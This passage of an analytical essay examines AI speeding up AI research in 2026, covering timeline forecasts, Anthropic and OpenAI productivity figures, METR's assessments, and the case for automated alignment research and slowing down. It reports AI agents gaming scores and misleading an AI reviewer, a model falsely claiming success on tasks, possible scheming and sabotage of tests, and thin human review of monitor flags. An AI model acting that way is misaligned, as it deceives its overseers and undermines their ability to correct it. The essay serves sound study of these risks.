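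3. AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. The project defines this as exceeding the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

For the first stage, the forecasters extended METR's trend in time horizons and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model then adjusts the date for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The speed of the last stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, the same comparison that r describes. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In some runs, AI becomes superintelligent within months of automating all research, and in others the explosion dies out until someone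 builds more chips.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to get a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, then moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His 10% date was mid-2027 and his 90% date was 2085. That gap of almost 58 years is wider than the corresponding 53-year gap in the Oxford poll, even though the model is far more detailed than the poll. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years.

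Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was initially late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that he had moved it to mid-2028 and that Lifland had moved his earlier by a similar amount. In August 2026, the project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier. It also said that it assumes AI companies will go as fast as technically feasible, so a government ban or a voluntary pause would make the dates later.

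The August update added two ways to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

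The same calculation would give the spring of 2030 if the speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and late 2027 if the doubling time were 3.5 months. So large errors in the starting values move the date by only a year or two. An end to the exponential trend could move it by much more, and Amdahl's law and the shortage of chips for experiments are both reasons to expect the trend to end. The full model allows for some of these effects. Very fast explosions became less likely in the model after the project also included the time needed to train each new system.

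Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and already had a date in mind. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have been biased. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

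The project's dates also depend heavily on the design of the model. The December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario. That change came mostly from a different way of modeling how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence about AI. By August 2026, the forecasters judged that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

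Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implied. The objection most weakens the time-horizon method, which the project now weights less heavily than uplift. But uplift also has a weakness, since many of the figures come from employees' opinions of their own productivity.

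According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's systems were improving at about twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. This doesn't show that r is above 1, because adding researchers speeds up progress at any value of r in the growth equation. Only what happens afterwards can show whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

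## What AI laboratories' use of AI in research shows

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI throughout their research, so their experience in 2026 is the first large test of whether AI speeds up its own development. The companies publish figures on how much of the work AI does, how much more each researcher gets done, and how fast new models improve. These measures are easy to confuse, but AI can do far more of the work without models improving much faster, because the steps AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law) and the supply of chips for experiments is limited.

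### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's simplest measure is the share of merged code (code added to the company's shared codebase) that its Claude models wrote. The company put this share at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Pistillo and colleagues report that it was above 90% by November. The share can't rise much further, and it doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

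Anthropic therefore also rates its AI R&D work on a scale proposed by researchers at Epoch AI, from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI works fully autonomously). At level 3, Claude does large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At level 4, Claude "leads" and people supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at level 3. Anthropic found no category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

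Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extended this trend. Mowshowitz quotes his estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. I put little weight on those dates. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People also presumably delegate the easiest work first, so the next quarter of the work may take longer to hand over than the first did.

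The ratings could also understate what AI does. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. The people who formally make decisions may also mostly accept the AI's recommendations. In one Anthropic trial, researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time.

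In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company's November post, *Research Acceleration: The Jagged Frontier*, reported a figure of 5.7 and gave agents' success rates for each category of research task. Running time is a weak measure of work, because an agent that runs all day and fails counts the same as one that succeeds.

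The success rates of OpenAI's agents generally rose from January to July on tasks of various lengths, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with an unclear outcome, which may overstate the success rates. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. The word "intern" is fairly apt, because these systems do real work but still need regular supervision.

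The same post has some indirect evidence about what limits research at OpenAI. In August the company restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, and the chips devoted to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of that reduction by using more chips for other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if computing power was scarcer than labour.

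### How much more each researcher gets done

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this would mean for research if a new line of code were as useful as an old one. He began with a standard formula from economics:

research output = C^a × N^(1−a)

C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work a researcher does, such as planning experiments, and a is the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa set a to one half and assumed that AI didn't help with the other work. Eight times as much code then produces √8 (about 2.8) times as much research.

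This formula lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every experiment instead needed fixed amounts of code and other work, a researcher who could code instantly would run twice as many experiments and have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much, so either the extra code was useful or they wasted a lot of effort on it. Kwa also tried a more general formula, in which the ease of replacing other work with code can vary, and the answer stayed close to 2.8 as long as researchers divided their time sensibly.

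The weakest assumption is that a new line of code is as valuable as an old one. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Some of the new code is barely useful, and people write it only because doing so now takes almost no effort. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the remaining code might have very little value.

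The table shows the effect of these corrections. Its last column uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under this rule, if computing power stays the same, the overall pace of research scales with output per researcher to the power 0.55.

| Assumption | Useful gain in code | Output per researcher | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new line is as useful as an old one | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
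| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines (Kwa's rough estimate) | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's suggestion | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone multiply output per researcher by about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, and his result depends heavily on one measure. Even in the most favourable row, an eightfold increase in code doesn't double the pace of research.

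Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In February, the median researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and the average reported gain for its successor, Mythos Preview, was fourfold, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* By October, users of the company's best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A true twelvefold gain would be close to Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but October's model presumably scores higher than the one they considered, so the gain would need to be even larger.

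There is good reason to doubt the twelvefold figure, which comes from informal polls on the company's Slack in which people voted with emoji. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. They were using older tools, which some of them had hardly used before, but the result shows how wrong such impressions can be. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, Greenblatt estimated that it was 1.6-fold. By his rule of thumb, a twelvefold gain would make research about four times as fast overall, which is roughly double what METR later found.

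People may also report how much faster they finish tasks with AI, when what matters is how much more useful their work is to their team. METR (2026) calls the first speed and the second value. A researcher who uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour, instead of two by hand, makes charts ten times as fast, but the extra eighteen may be of little use. Measuring the gain properly would require comparing the same researchers working with and without AI, as the news site The Decoder notes, and no laboratory has published such an experiment.

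### Whether AI can choose good research

The AI Futures Project expects most of the acceleration to come from research taste, but there is much less evidence that AI has research taste than that it can code.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two cases are very few, and authors may judge other people's work on their own questions harshly. But the agents failed at the part of research that people still seem to do mostly themselves, judging by Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures.

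*TasteVal*, an October 2026 study by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI is getting better at proposing experiments and at research judgement. They also describe a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and a person only set the overall direction. These findings don't contradict those of Kirgis and colleagues, because AI systems can improve at these skills without yet being good enough to work alone.

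### METR's two checks on Anthropic

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before reaching that point. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

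For its second check, METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

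The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering the other evidence too, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

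The confidence interval makes the index result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

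When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offered two explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

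METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. In May, by contrast, Todd had thought an unusually large training run was one of the two most likely explanations for Mythos Preview's high scores. The other was chance or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. It thought other causes had been important in late 2025. One staff member thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

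Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. The assessment is also not fully independent of earlier work, since two of its contributors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, had helped to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

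### Did AI double the pace of research?

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Six weeks later, METR reported that the pace had roughly doubled. The two reports measured different things, so their findings don't contradict each other.

| 2026 | Document | Speed-up | What the figure covers |
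|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card | "Well short of" a doubling | Effect of AI alone |
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | Less than 2 times | Effect of AI alone |
| September | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Effect of AI alone |
| November | METR's assessment | About 2 times | All causes, on well-specified tasks |

If models improve twice as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times as fast. METR's central estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled the pace. For AI alone to double it, models would have to improve at least 2.25 times as fast as before, which is well within METR's range. Neither METR nor Anthropic can rule out that AI has doubled the pace or that it is some way short of doing so.

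The system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times on the same index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got 1.9 because its newer data included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October.

Whether a doubling is "sustained" depends on more than one model. In April, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of that trend. Opus 4.7, which followed it, was only one point above the trend. The unreleased models make it less likely that Mythos was an exception, which would have been a reasonable conclusion from these two models alone.

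Anthropic's public statements seem to have somewhat understated the acceleration. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August risk report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

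The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters mainly because Anthropic has tied its safety commitments to it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a filing with US securities regulators on 2 November, before its planned share sale, Anthropic said it might soon reach this threshold. It was also considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions.

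In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 biological-anchors forecast and now works at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed it. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis. The threshold is hard to apply because it depends on how much of a speed-up AI caused, and Anthropic's own researchers disagree about that.

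### Has progress kept speeding up?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI progress has not kept accelerating. He converted the scores of Anthropic's models to Epoch AI's original index to compare them with those of OpenAI's and Google's models, and found that Mythos Preview was roughly on the existing trend. He also cites the slow growth of time horizons in OpenAI's own research.

Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, its models could have improved twice as fast while the industry's best models improved at a steady rate. METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation. But Naam compared Anthropic with other companies using the scores of released models, and much of the evidence that Anthropic's acceleration has lasted comes from models that only its staff have used. The two indexes also differ.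 Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's gives more weight to coding and to long tasks that an agent does alone, which are the skills most likely to speed up AI research.

Naam is right that faster progress isn't the same as progress that keeps accelerating. METR compared one year with the 19 months before it, so its headline figure can't show whether progress was still accelerating at the end of that year. Even a single boost to the rate of progress from AI would bring later milestones closer. A goal that was 16 years away at the old rate would be eight years away at double the rate, provided that all the necessary skills improved as quickly as performance on the index's well-specified tasks. There is no evidence that skills in robotics and other physical work have improved that quickly.

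METR didn't expect limits on algorithms, chips or data to be a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. The result surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In November the AI Futures Project titled its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

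The models Anthropic trains over the next year will be a better test of that forecast than anything it has published. If AI is driving a self-sustaining acceleration, their scores should rise faster than they did between October 2025 and October 2026, without a matching increase in staff or computing power. If the scores keep rising at the same doubled rate, AI will have made research faster without starting the feedback Good described.

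## Whether designing better AI should come first

AI already speeds up AI research at the leading companies, but that doesn't settle whether this research should come before other uses of AI. The best argument for putting it first is that an improved machine does every later task faster, including cancer research, engineering and the next round of AI design.

### When improving first pays

An invented example, whose numbers come from none of the writers discussed here, shows how strong this argument can be. A developer has five years and a machine that does one unit of useful work a year. It can use the machine for all five years, or spend the first year having it design a successor and use the successor for the other four. If the successor does s units a year, improving first wins when

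4s > 5, or s > 1.25.

The successor has to be only slightly more than 25% better. With ten years available the threshold falls to 1.11, and with two years it rises to 2. The argument is stronger still if the developer can repeat the step. Suppose each year of design doubles the machine's productivity:

| Years spent on design | Units of work per year afterwards | Years left | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
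| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Spending three or four years on design first produces more than three times as much as starting work immediately. But a developer who always improves the AI first, as in the last row, never starts the other work.

The successor might also be unusable. If the chance of that is 50% and the developer finds out too late to return to the old machine, the expected work is 0.5 × 4s, so improving first gets more done only if s is above 2.5. If the developer notices after the first year and uses the old machine for the other four, s only has to be above 1.5. The value of improving first therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can recognise a bad successor.

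The total also doesn't show who benefits or when. If the successor is twice as productive, designing it first matches the output of immediate work only after two years, so anyone who needed a result sooner is worse off. A faster machine also may not speed up every task, since a three-year clinical trial still takes three years.

The most serious omission is that a successor can be worse than useless. Suppose it is three times as productive as the old machine and has a 90% chance of working properly, but a 10% chance of doing harm equal to H units of work. Improving first then wins only if

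0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × H > 5, or H < 58.

A disaster that cancelled out more than 58 years of the old machine's work would make improving first the worse choice, even at a 10% risk. If the successor could permanently take control away from people, H would be far larger than that, and the choice would depend almost entirely on how small the developer could make the risk. (The old machine may be dangerous too, so only the extra risk from the successor counts.)

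### Using AI on other problems first

AI systems can already do valuable work outside AI research. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Chips that are running agents on AI research can't run agents on mathematics or medicine at the same time.

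Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a reason to want medical results soon, but it doesn't settle whether to work on medicine directly or to improve AI first. If better AI would find cures much faster, patients who can wait should prefer that AI be improved first.

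A developer can do both by dividing its chips between AI research and other work. If AI experiments bring smaller gains as the developer runs more of them, putting every chip into self-improvement is probably a mistake, even on the argument's own terms.

### Alignment research first

Another proposal is to still use AI to improve AI, but to start with alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Good's condition that the machine should tell people how to control it suggests a similar approach.

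In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align ever more capable systems. To make the first such researcher trustworthy, OpenAI planned to have AI help people judge work that was too difficult for them to judge alone. It also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to train misaligned models deliberately to see whether its tests could detect them. The company gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

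The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips. One said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said publicly that the company needed to keep stepping up its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

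This history shows that a company can announce alignment research as a priority and then use its chips for something else. Outsiders therefore have little reason to rely on a promise to put alignment first unless they can check how much computing power the research receives. We can learn little from this history about whether the technical plan could have worked, because the team never had the resources to try it.

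Carlsmith, who wrote the 2020 review of the brain's computing power, has since made a more detailed case for the same approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He fears that AI will speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human experts. He wants to build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best people. He argues that if people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this less powerful system, which could then help them with the rest. It might succeed even where people alone would fail.

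Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working, but that any of three problems could defeat it. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. The AI may be scheming (secretly working towards its own goals) and may sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas. Developers may also not give the work enough time, staff and computing power, as happened at OpenAI. He also considers routes that don't need automated alignment research, such as a long global pause, or using AI to develop whole brain emulation, which would provide very fast researchers with human values. He supports some of these but thinks it unwise to rely on any.

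Another difficulty with doing alignment first is that AI as good as the best alignment researchers could presumably do much of the research on capabilities too. A company with such a system has to keep choosing to devote enough of it to alignment.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The best test so far of automated alignment research gives some support to this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

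Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores, and tried again. The rules barred the agents from simply copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 60% to 80%, for example, scored 50% because it closed half the gap to a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

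For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. A more useful result is that the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, so they could apparently choose a direction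 for this kind of work themselves.

One experiment came close to OpenAI's original plan, in which weaker AI aligns stronger AI. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the weaker and stronger models differed by only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some training with alignment data. The result doesn't show that the method would work across a large gap in ability.

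The monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 did the checking, so it may have missed some.

### Why some results are easier to check

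Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that benchmarks can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about the rest of alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could convince people that dangerous AI is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

They call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether someone has done it correctly, and fuzzy if they can't be sure. Carlsmith similarly separates raising a number, doing ordinary science, and conceptual research that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Alignment research includes all of these:

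| Research problem | How people can check the answer | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a model's score on an honesty benchmark | Run the benchmark again | The model may be honest only on questions like these |
| Find out whether a training method works on larger models | Repeat the experiment | It may fail on models more capable than any yet built |
| Decide whether a new AI is safe to deploy | Judge all the evidence together | The AI may behave differently once it can do serious harm |

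In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Mistakes in AI capabilities research show up quickly, because a model that scores badly is plainly not an improvement. But the final test of whether a powerful AI is safe is to deploy it where it could cause a catastrophe, and if the catastrophe is large enough, people can't learn from the mistake.

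They must therefore combine indirect evidence, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose ten papers support the safety of a new AI, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the AI is dangerous only if all ten are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. These figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use ten such papers to make the same point. AI-written papers are especially likely to share mistakes when copies of one model wrote them all.

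Human researchers also make these errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's to be harder to find, partly because developers train AI on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Current models already misreport their work. GPT-5.5, for example, falsely claimed success on impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues show that AI can do a useful part of alignment research cheaply, but they say their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. Their study does not test whether AI can judge whether its successor is safe. Benchmarks and simulated conversations may not settle that question, because Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned.

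Carlsmith would respond by using automated researchers first on problems that experiments can settle, including detecting scheming and helping people judge difficult work. Better checking methods would then make it safer to automate the conceptual research. This is the most sensible version of doing alignment first, but it depends on improving those checking methods, an area where Bowkis and colleagues see very little progress so far.

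### Errors that pass to the next generation

An undetected error matters more if the faulty AI helps to build its successor. Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, use "Handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research, including its review and its major decisions, from people to AI agents. They warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent could influence the training of the next model or sabotage the tests that would have exposed it. Each new model would then be both misaligned and more capable.

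Even a small chance of error adds up over many generations of AI. If safety checks have a 5% chance of missing a serious fault in each generation, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in ten generations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Faster self-improvement would shorten the time between generations, leaving people less time to find the fault.

People already see very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

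Pistillo and colleagues report no case in which misalignment passed from one generation of models to the next, so the cycle is a plausible but unobserved danger. Later models might not inherit a fault if they are trained differently, and better tests might find a fault that earlier tests missed. But these safeguards are weaker if the same agents supply both the training and the tests. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they will never leave to AI, and to plant flaws in the agents' work to measure how often human reviewers catch them.

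### Slowing down, and the problem of competition

A developer could also postpone or slow the automation of AI research. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for a way to slow AI. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web, and soon passed 1,200. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

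The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not call for a pause. Someone could therefore sign it while believing that AI should design better AI now, as long as governments could slow the process later.

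Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress in capabilities. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. He proposed first giving independent evaluators permanent access to each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

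The usual reply is that no developer can risk waiting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The letter, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

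This reply explains why companies hurry, but it doesn't show that hurrying is good. If it is correct, it supports a binding agreement rather than designing better AI as fast as possible. A company could also still take some steps alone. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators before any rival had agreed to, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman then promised the same for OpenAI.

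Agreeing on the pace itself looks much harder. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the misalignment cycle, because that cycle begins with the agents a company uses internally.

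Amodei believes a company can compete and still make the industry safer by setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

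### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts. People disagree about how much better a successor would be, how likely it is to be dangerous, and whether anyone would notice in time. They also disagree about whether AI can do the alignment research that is hard to check, and whether rivals would slow down if one company did. Experiments and inspections could narrow some of these disagreements. On one of these questions, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

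Even if everyone accepted the same probabilities, some people would still disagree. In an invented example, delaying self-improvement by a year means 10 million more deaths from disease but lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The delay prevents 8 million deaths on average but causes 10 million, so a person who counts only people now alive should oppose it. Someone who also cares about the generations that would never be born if AI killed everyone should probably support it. If the delay lowered the risk by a full percentage point, it would prevent 80 million deaths on average, and both should support it.

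People who agree on which choice has the better expected result can also disagree about who may make it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the companies take the risks while the consequences may fall on the public. Someone who thinks such a risk needs public consent would object to a company starting the process alone, even if its calculation were correct. Someone who gives great weight to keeping AI out of the hands of authoritarian governments might consider losing the lead to one of them worse than the added danger of going faster.
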